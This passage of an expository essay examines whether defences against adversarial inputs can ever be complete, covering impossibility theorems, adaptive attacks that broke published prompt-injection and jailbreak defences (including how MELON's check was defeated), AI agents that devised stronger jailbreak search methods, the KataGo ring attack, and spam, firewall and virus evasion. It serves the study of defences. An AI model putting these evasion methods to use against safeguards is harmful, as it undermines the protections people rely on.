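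Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The rule must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are all safe. By continuity, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the rule fails to make every prompt safe. The same argument works in any other connected space, because the safe region has a boundary that the rule must leave unchanged.

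The researchers had a computer check the proofs, and the theorem is correct. But it guarantees only that some prompt scores exactly τ, and that prompt may be harmless. In the example, a rule could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace every larger number with 0.5. This rule is continuous, and no rewritten prompt scores above 0.5. If harm begins at 0.6, the rule prevents all of it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to set the threshold where borderline behaviour is harmless.

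They also show that some prompts stay above the threshold if, roughly, the score rises faster near the boundary than the rewriting can lower it. Only some rules have this weakness, and the rule in the example does not.

The assumption of a connected space fails for text because prompts are strings of discrete tokens. If we measure distance by the number of edits, any two different prompts are at least one edit apart. Every rule then counts as continuous, because a change smaller than one edit leaves the prompt the same. A rule that leaves safe prompts alone and replaces every unsafe prompt with "Please say that you cannot help" therefore has all three properties.

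Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space. This is true, but the point where the defence fails may then lie between real prompts. Suppose one prompt is at 0 on a line and has a score of 0.2, and another is at 1 and has a score of 0.8. A continuous score must equal 0.5 somewhere between them, but if no string of tokens corresponds to that point, no user can type it.

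They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't require continuity or connectedness. If a rule leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For example, if the rule replaces an unsafe prompt C with a safe prompt A, the model receives A whether the user sent A or C, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

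This does the defender very little harm. The rule is meant to keep C away from the model, and a developer who wants to investigate attacks can store the original prompts before rewriting them, as Bhatt and colleagues recommend. Every filter that gives the same refusal to many prompts loses information in this way. The theorem takes the score as given, so it does not address the hard part, which is deciding which prompts are unsafe.

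An experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrates how much the result depends on continuity. The researchers placed prompts on a grid according to how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how strongly they appealed to authority. Of the 82 grid cells with data, 66 were unsafe. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a defence could move each prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. These defences jump from cell to cell, so the theorem does not apply to them:

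| Largest move allowed | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| No move | 66 |
| 1 step | 55 |
| 3 steps | 29 |
| 5 steps | 3 |
| 8 steps | 0 |

The table shows that the theorem does not rule out a defence that makes jumps. It does not show that such a defence would work in practice, because the defences moved points on a grid and did not rewrite real prompts. A smooth defence left 68 cells unsafe, but the researchers had designed it to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score fastest.

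Ordinary filters are also discontinuous, since they can accept one prompt and reject another that differs by a single word. Bhatt and colleagues give classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences they have in mind, but they list discrete classifiers among the defences their theorem does not cover, along with blocklists, safety training, output filters and human review.

### Gödel's theorem and filters

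The broadest of these conclusions comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of rules can block every adversarial prompt, whatever the design of the AI system. The argument uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel from 1931. Roughly, it states that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The proof follows a version from 1974 by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs:

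1. A policy that blocks some prompts blocks infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block.
2. Pick a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Now write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which it finds a proof of that statement.
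4. The program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of n. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, its total length is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever found a proof, it would output x with only 10,020 bits, although the proof says that this takes more than a million. So it never finds one.

Some true statements about blocked prompts therefore have no proof. This is essentially Chaitin's theorem, and the argument holds as long as the proof checker accepts only true statements.

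Vassilev then concludes that adversarial prompts exist that will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The statement without a proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether x is harmful or whether the policy blocks it. The policy already blocks x, because the argument considers only blocked prompts. The program in the third step needs a way to list these prompts in order to run. A filter can reject a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

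The theorem does not imply that every filter can be evaded, because it also holds for filters that nothing can evade. One example is a filter that rejects every prompt. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts, and for some of them nobody can prove how long the shortest program is. The theorem also applies to a more useful system that accepts ten approved requests and rejects everything else, and nothing evades that system either.

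Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The proof covers the case where short programs can output every blocked prompt, which makes the statement about program length false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot prove the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement without a proof, so a false one does not satisfy it. A smaller n might avoid this case, but the statement would still be about program length.

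Some undecidability proofs address the right property, such as the proof that no program detects every computer virus. To prove Vassilev's conclusion, one would have to show that every filter that accepts enough harmless prompts also accepts a harmful one. That requires a definition of harm and a condition a filter must meet to count as useful, and Vassilev's proof has neither.

The paper also has a more practical argument, which does not depend on Gödel. Vassilev notes that a request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three send the same words, a filter that sees only those words has to treat them alike. It must either refuse the historian or help the thief, unless the system can find an answer that is useful to the historian and harmless in the thief's hands. This limits any filter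 that reads only text, even one that understands language perfectly. The argument applies to requests with both legitimate and illegitimate uses, and does not show that a filter must miss requests that are harmful whoever sends them.

Vassilev published the paper in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST (2026) announced it as a mathematical proof that supports a new approach to AI security. According to NIST, it shows that a fixed set of guardrails (filters and other safeguards) "is not universally robust" against prompts that attackers adapt to those guardrails. For the reasons above, the proof does not establish this, although the claim may well be true of the filters that companies use.

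According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST advises that organizations can still harden their AI systems but should stop relying on safeguards they install once. They should keep monitoring and testing the systems and update the safeguards as they learn of new attacks. Security teams already treat other software this way. The advice is sensible even if a perfect filter is possible, because nobody knows how to build one that is also useful for general requests.

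Vassilev adds that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt, and that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. Defenders should therefore search for new adversarial prompts themselves and add rules against them. More general rules help more. If a rule blocks only a single string, the attacker can look for another with the same effect, as in Maloyan's experiments with planted triggers.

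## How attacks and patches follow one another

Developers already search for inputs that defeat their systems and patch the weaknesses they find, and attackers respond with new inputs. A typical round has four steps:

1. A developer builds a defence, tests it on known attacks and releases it.
2. An attacker searches for inputs that defeat this particular defence.
3. The developer trains the system on those inputs or adds a filter that catches them.
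4. The attacker searches again, now against the patched system.

*Position* recounts several rounds of attacks and defenses for image classifiers, in quick succession. Adversarial training stopped attacks that took a single gradient step, so attackers switched to many small steps. Defenders responded with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on a first network's probabilities instead of plain labels, but attackers defeated that too.

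The attacker has an advantage in every round because the developer has to finish the defence before the attacker starts work on it. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence or tuned against it.

### Why old attacks make a weak test

Many developers test a defence only on a fixed set of old attacks. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks and blocks those exact strings. The filter stops all 1,000, but an attacker can get any of them past it by changing a word. Real defences generalize better than this, but many developers train them on known attacks and then test them on similar ones, and a new attack may not resemble either set. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

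An attack's low success rate may also have little to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection in AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or banking software. With a fixed, hand-written attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the planted instruction in only 0.3% of cases even without a defence, so almost any defence added to it would look nearly perfect on this test.

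### The record of broken defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists the main studies of image defences. By its count, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke eight defences in 2018, Florian Tramèr and colleagues 13 in 2020, and Francesco Croce and colleagues nine in 2022. The developers of the 13 defences had already tried their own adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

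As in the early experiments on PDF files, developers often thought a network was robust when its gradient was only hidden. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, the gradient is usually zero, but an attacker can calculate a useful one from a smooth approximation of the rounding.

These counts are not failure rates, because the attackers chose which defences to attack. Adversarial training that computes new attacks throughout training has held up fairly well. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used it to reach a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10, though only against the kind of attack used in training.

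Defences for language models have done worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them, most of which had reported near-zero attack success:

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Protective wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
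| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

The defences faced different tests, so the table does not rank them. Fixed attacks from a public test succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time.

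The defence MELON was easier to break when attackers knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, planted text must have caused them. Attackers who searched for such text without knowing about this check succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of it, they found text that made the model act differently in the two runs, and their success rate rose to 95%.

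Most of the attacks came from search programs that propose a prompt, score the result and build on the best attempts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. On a subset of the tests, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while a search program succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the people, because a defence counted as defeated if any one of them succeeded.

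Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. Their results therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not that it is cheap. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an attack worked. Another language model reads the earlier attempts and their scores, guesses why they failed and writes a new one, and it gets only six tries at this. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

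| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three are filters. PIGuard's 28% is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, partly because their search had access to the filter's confidence score. A defence's measured strength therefore depends on how hard the attacker tries.

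The filters did worst when the user let the material the agent read determine its actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard, attacks then succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. In such material, an attacker can plant text that looks like an ordinary entry rather than an instruction. With PIGuard or Protect AI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. Defences that restrict an agent's actions, such as DRIFT, mostly held up better.

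### AI agents as attackers

Breaking a defence used to take a specialist days or weeks, so most defences never faced an adaptive attack from anyone but their developers. AI agents could change that. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 published image defences, along with 24 rewritten for a course to be easy for students to understand. An attack succeeded if it cut the defended network's accuracy to less than half.

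The best agent of early 2025 broke 11 of the 51 published defences, while a different agent broke 18 of the 24 course versions. Messy research code caused much of the difference in success rates. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and could calculate gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library. Many of the other 40 defences may therefore have survived because their code was hard to use rather than because they were robust.

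A year later, agents were inventing better attack methods. In *Claudini*, an agent started with more than 30 published search methods and their results. It repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of compute, and used the result to plan the next one. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI filter with downloadable weights. The agent's best method got 80% of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

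Another of the agent's methods succeeded in all 50 tests on a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agent had developed it on other models, using a task unrelated to prompt injection. The attack only had to make the model write one particular word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a complicated plan.

Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning known ideas. The methods also need access to the target's weights, so they do not work directly on models that companies keep private. A model's developer has that access and can run the same kind of search before releasing a defence. *Claudini* proposes this as the minimum test for any new defence.

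### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

With language models, people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues recommend studying formal, well-defined problems, where researchers can measure progress. The board game Go is such a problem, because its rules define exactly which moves an attacker may make and who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, or passing. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass.

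*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position but had no access to its weights.

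The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, while KataGo was behind under the formal scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

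The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or so before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

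The attacker loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

- Training on the attack: KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, and later added positions from newer attacks.
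- Repeated rounds: the researchers alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo.
- A different network: KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

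Each defended program still lost to attackers trained against it:

| Program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo trained on the attack, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on the attack, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on the attack, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
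| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the earlier attackers, and one new attacker that did well at 512 visits almost always lost at 4,096. But all the attacks except the gift of two stones were versions of the same ring trick. A person who understands the trick can defend against every version and can teach a beginner to do the same. The programs learned to handle the versions in their training games without learning the general idea.

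### Whether the rounds converge

Go has a finite number of positions, so in principle a developer could eventually remove every flaw. How quickly patches help depends on how the flaws are distributed. Suppose that each try by an attacker has a 1% chance of hitting a flaw, and that each patch removes one flaw completely. Compare two cases:

- The system has 100 flaws, and the attacker is equally likely to hit each of them.
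- The system has a million flaws with a long tail of rare ones. The second most common is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on.

In the second case, let H(m) be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. If the developer patches the m most common flaws first, the chance per try falls from 1% to

1% × (1 − H(m)/H(1,000,000)),

where H(1,000,000) is about 14.4.

| Flaws patched | Chance per try, 100 equal flaws | Chance per try, long tail |
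|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.93% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 0.80% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.69% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | – | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | – | 0.32% |

If 100 flaws are equally easy to find, each patch lowers an attacker's remaining chance of finding one by a larger percentage than the patch before. The first patch lowers it by 1%, the 91st by 10%, and the last by 100%. If a few flaws are easy to find and a long tail of others is hard to find, the first patch lowers the chance by 7% and the hundredth by only about 0.1%. In this second case, an attacker needs about 310 tries on average to find a flaw after 10,000 patches, compared with 100 at the start.

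The model leaves out three things. Attackers learn from their failures, so they do not search at random. A patch can remove a whole family of flaws, as understanding the ring trick would. And retraining can create new flaws, so the number of flaws may not fall.

A small experiment fits the pattern of one flaw replacing another. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies neural networks that interpret error signals in quantum computers. It reports that adversarial training cut successful attacks at the network's weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

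In the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues found that over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. If developers could find many different attacks with little computing, they might be able to train a program on enough of them that it resists the rest too. They have not yet done so, and a new attacker beat the defended program at 512 visits using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into that program.

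### The rising price of a jailbreak

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks difficult enough. The AI company Anthropic has taken this approach with filters that target universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. A language model uses the list to generate many training examples, which the developers vary and combine with a large collection of harmless text. They train one filter to check prompts and another to check the answer as the model writes it. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

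Checking prompts and answers separately leaves a gap, because an answer may look harmless without the question. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore use a filter that checks the answer together with the conversation. To save compute, a small filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. If the small filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, and the larger one uses 100 but checks only 1% of exchanges, the average is 2 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the larger filter checked them all. They also use simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, which the model has to calculate anyway.

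The complete system uses one-fortieth as much computation as its basic version, which runs the conversation filter on every exchange. The complete system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those refusals may be correct, so the false refusal rate is at most that high. A service with a billion requests a day could still mistakenly refuse up to 500,000 of them.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That standard is hard for an attacker to meet, and the result doesn't show how many attackers got a detailed answer to one or two questions.

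Independent tests also found that jailbreaks have come to require more effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

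These gains are uneven. Davies put the time at 5 hours for requests about biological weapons or similar misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours depending on the company. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so the improvement seems to come from companies' work on safeguards and not just from more capable models.

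The need for seven hours of expert work will stop most casual users but not a determined group, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it until the developer notices. Human working time may also become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is, because attacks can be automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

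### Patching a program and retraining a network

Ordinary software also goes through rounds of attack and repair, but its developers can often find the exact code at fault and replace it. The fix may be incomplete, and it protects only the computers that install it, but programmers can inspect it and check that the fault is gone.

The passing rule in Go was a patch of this kind. A few lines of ordinary code outside the neural network block premature passes in any position the attacker sets up. The rule did nothing about the ring trick, and nobody knows how to write a similarly simple rule that recognizes every endangered ring without weakening KataGo's normal play.

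Developers can retrain a network on examples of the failure. No single weight contains the fault, and training adjusts many weights at once until the network does better on the examples. This also changes the network's answers to other inputs, with no guarantee that they improve.

A model update can make attacks more successful, as tests of successive Claude models show. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% against the minor update that followed. With that update, the success rate of a single persuasive message, one of the easiest attacks to carry out, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The study attributes part of the overall change to differences in how often the models refuse to answer, but describes the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness.

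Older tricks that disguise a request by encoding it or splitting it up had mostly stopped working, with at most 0.2% of attempts succeeding in campaigns of 50,000. A developer who tested only these tricks would have missed the new weakness, so the study recommends running new tests on every version, separately for each kind of harm.

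## Whether hand-written rules have the same weakness

If a hand-written rule has a fault, a developer can edit the rule instead of retraining a network. Whether that ends the cycle of attacks and patches depends on what the rule is for.

Some rules approximate a concept that nobody can define exactly, such as spam, malware or abuse. An attacker can look for examples that the rule misses. Other rules are themselves the requirement. The rules of chess define which moves are legal, and a file format's grammar defines which files are valid. A program that applies such a rule correctly makes no mistakes for an attacker to exploit.

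### Word scores in spam filters

The simplest spam filters are linear. They add up the scores of the words in a message and block it if the total is too high. The scores usually come from word counts in past mail, but a person can read them as a list of rules.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added or replaced, so changing more than 20 words in a message always results in a net loss. The filter's owner earns one point for each correct decision, loses one for each missed spam message and loses ten for each blocked legitimate message.

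The researchers calculated the spammer's cheapest changes and then built a second filter that expects them. For each message it receives, this filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed, out of 481:

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
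|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter is built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, which a real developer would have to guess. When the game with added words continued for more rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer overused began to count as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them until they looked innocent again, then went back to using them.

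A spammer who doesn't know the scores can still find useful words, as Lowd and Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which scores each word separately. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the scores together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words get half of the blocked spam through:

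| Spammer's method | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose words that are common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Send test messages to find words that help | 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Send more test messages to find the best words | 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages in normal use, but it was easier to fool with test messages because it gave a few words very large scores. One word supplied 63% of the change that a typical blocked message needed to get through.

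Retraining the filters on altered messages restored their detection rates. But the researchers tested the retrained filters with the same word lists, and a spammer could search for new words.

### A firewall with 62 expert rules

Experts wrote the rules of ModSecurity, an open-source firewall for websites. It tries to block attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a database command into a web form so that the database runs it. The standard rule set has 62 rules for this attack. Each rule is a text pattern with a severity from 2 to 5. The firewall adds up the severities of the rules that match a request and blocks the request if the total is above a threshold.

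Suppose the threshold is 4 and an attack matches two rules, with severities of 5 and 3. If the attacker rewrites the attack so that it no longer matches the first rule, the total falls from 8 to 3 and the request gets through.

In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) tested the firewall with a program that rewrites an attack at random without changing its effect. The program keeps the versions that lower the firewall's score, and can query the firewall up to 2,000 times. The researchers then kept the experts' patterns but replaced the severities with weights that a linear classifier had learned from examples. Finally, they retrained the weights with rewritten attacks included.

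They used one dataset of artificial queries and another based on real web traffic. The table gives the share of attacks that each version detected, before and after rewriting, with thresholds that block 1% of legitimate requests:

| Version | Artificial queries | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' severities, default rules | 63.9%, then 34.3% | 92.8%, then 59.5% |
| Experts' severities, all 62 rules | 61.0%, then 39.1% | 75.7%, then 30.9% |
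| Learned weights | 86.8%, then 64.0% | 99.4%, then 69.9% |
| Learned weights, adversarial training | 85.3%, then 82.6% | 99.3%, then 93.5% |

The expert rules were therefore easy to evade. Turning on all of them made detection worse on real traffic, because the extra rules also match legitimate requests, so the threshold has to be higher to keep false alarms at 1%.

The rewriting program evaded more than a third of the rules. Some other rules still matched after the rewriting, and a few matched only because of it. Adversarial training shifted weight to these two groups, which explains much of the improvement.

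The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights, because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of traffic used in the test. They also used the same rewriting program for training and testing, although it produced new attacks against each version. A different program might find other ways through, and Floris and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still evade the retrained system. The rewriting program also had access to the firewall's score, whereas a real attacker may learn only whether the firewall blocked a request.

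Experts wrote the patterns used in all four versions, so the experiment does not compare rules with a neural network that reads the request itself. It does show that having experts write the rules gave no protection against a search for gaps between them.

### Thousands of small tests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is this pixel brighter than 0.4?", that ends in a score. Each tree is easy to read. For better accuracy, developers train hundreds of trees and add up their scores.

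*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compared two systems built from decision trees with five other classifiers, including a small neural network, at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Both tree systems were accurate, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to fool by all four measures of distance used.

Part of the reason may be that a tiny change to the input can change the result of a test. If a pixel has a value of 0.401 and the threshold is 0.4, lowering the value by 0.002 changes the result. An attacker who finds many pixels close to a threshold can change many scores while hardly altering the picture. Because a tree's score changes in jumps, this weakness is also evidence that adversarial examples do not require the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for them in neural networks.

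Kantchelian and colleagues proved that for some sets of trees, finding any input that gets a particular label is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But for trees produced by ordinary training, a standard optimization program still found the smallest change to an input that would make them mislabel it.

The researchers then trained one of the tree systems on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with at most 28 changed pixels. After this training, an attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other classifier in the study, but the system became easier to fool by the other three measures.

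The model also had 1,000 trees with up to six levels of tests, so it could contain as many as 63,000 tests. A person can read any one test but cannot check what they all do together. Rules are therefore easy to inspect only when there are few of them or they interact in simple ways.

### The gap between wording and purpose

Rules for loose concepts also fail when nobody is attacking them. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat called these programs brittle because they failed abruptly outside the cases their developers had anticipated. In one of his examples, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles, because its rules cover spots and colours but none requires the patient to be alive.

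Lenat's answer was to write down common sense as well. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project that went on for decades and collected millions of hand-written statements. A rule that patients must be alive is easy to add once someone has thought of the car, but it is hard to think of every such case in advance.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar problem in 1958, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The wording does not settle these cases, so somebody has to decide them. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that even the apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the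 rule should keep it out.

More precise wording removes doubt about what a rule covers, but not the gap between the rule and its purpose. Suppose the park bans anything motorized that weighs more than 50 kilograms. A program could apply this rule without error, but it would keep out a heavy electric wheelchair and let in a fast 49-kilogram motor scooter. If people want to ride in the park, manufacturers will start making scooters that weigh just under the limit.

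A judge can consider a rule's purpose when deciding whether it covers a new kind of scooter, but a program applies only the wording unless its developers also give it a way to judge purpose. Using a language model for this brings back the weaknesses of a trained network.

### Why no virus detector is always right

For computer viruses, there is a proof that no program can tell perfectly which programs are harmful. It holds even with an exact definition of a virus, so it does not depend on the vagueness that Hart described. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and argued as follows:

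1. Suppose that a detector can examine any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program that runs the detector on a copy of itself. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.
3. If the detector answers "virus", it is wrong, because the program infects nothing.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", it is also wrong, because the program then infects another one.

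So no detector can be right about every program. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, describe a small gap that Franz Steinparz found in this argument. If the detector infects other programs whenever it runs, the program in the second step is a virus because it runs the detector, and the answer "virus" is correct.

Cohen later gave a proof without this gap, based on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Evans explains the connection in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, starting with any program and redirecting everything it writes to temporary copies of files, so that it cannot infect anything. Evans then adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. The new program is a virus if and only if the original program stops, because otherwise it never reaches the added instruction.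 A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The same method works for almost any question about what programs do. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a program has it, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever delete a file. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain word, which are easy to answer.

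David Chess and Steve White extended the result to a single virus that keeps rewriting itself. According to Selçuk and colleagues, they described a virus that no program can detect without false alarms, even a program written by someone who has a sample of the virus and understands it completely. For any proposed detector, one possible form of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts.

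These proofs do not rule out a detector that catches every virus but also rejects some harmless programs. If a cautious detector flags Cohen's self-contradictory program, the program does nothing, and the only harm is a false alarm. A computer that runs only programs from an approved list also keeps out every virus if the approved programs are clean, but it rejects much harmless software. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms. A detector that rejects every program is a counterexample to his claim that some virus can get around any detector.

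The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states. If a program that receives no outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so in principle a detector could run it until it stops or repeats. But as Evans notes, this would take far too long. A computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

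Filters for spam or prompts do not face this obstacle. An email does not run the filter and then act on the result. A language model's answer has a maximum length, so a filter can run the model to get its answer. Deciding whether that answer is harmful is still difficult, but not for Cohen's reason. The virus proof therefore does not support Vassilev's claim that no AI design can have a complete set of rules.

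### When the rule is the requirement

The attacks on KataGo show the difference between the two uses of rules within one program. Ordinary code can check whether a move is legal, but nobody has an exact rule for who is ahead. The attackers won because KataGo's neural network wrongly evaluated who was ahead.

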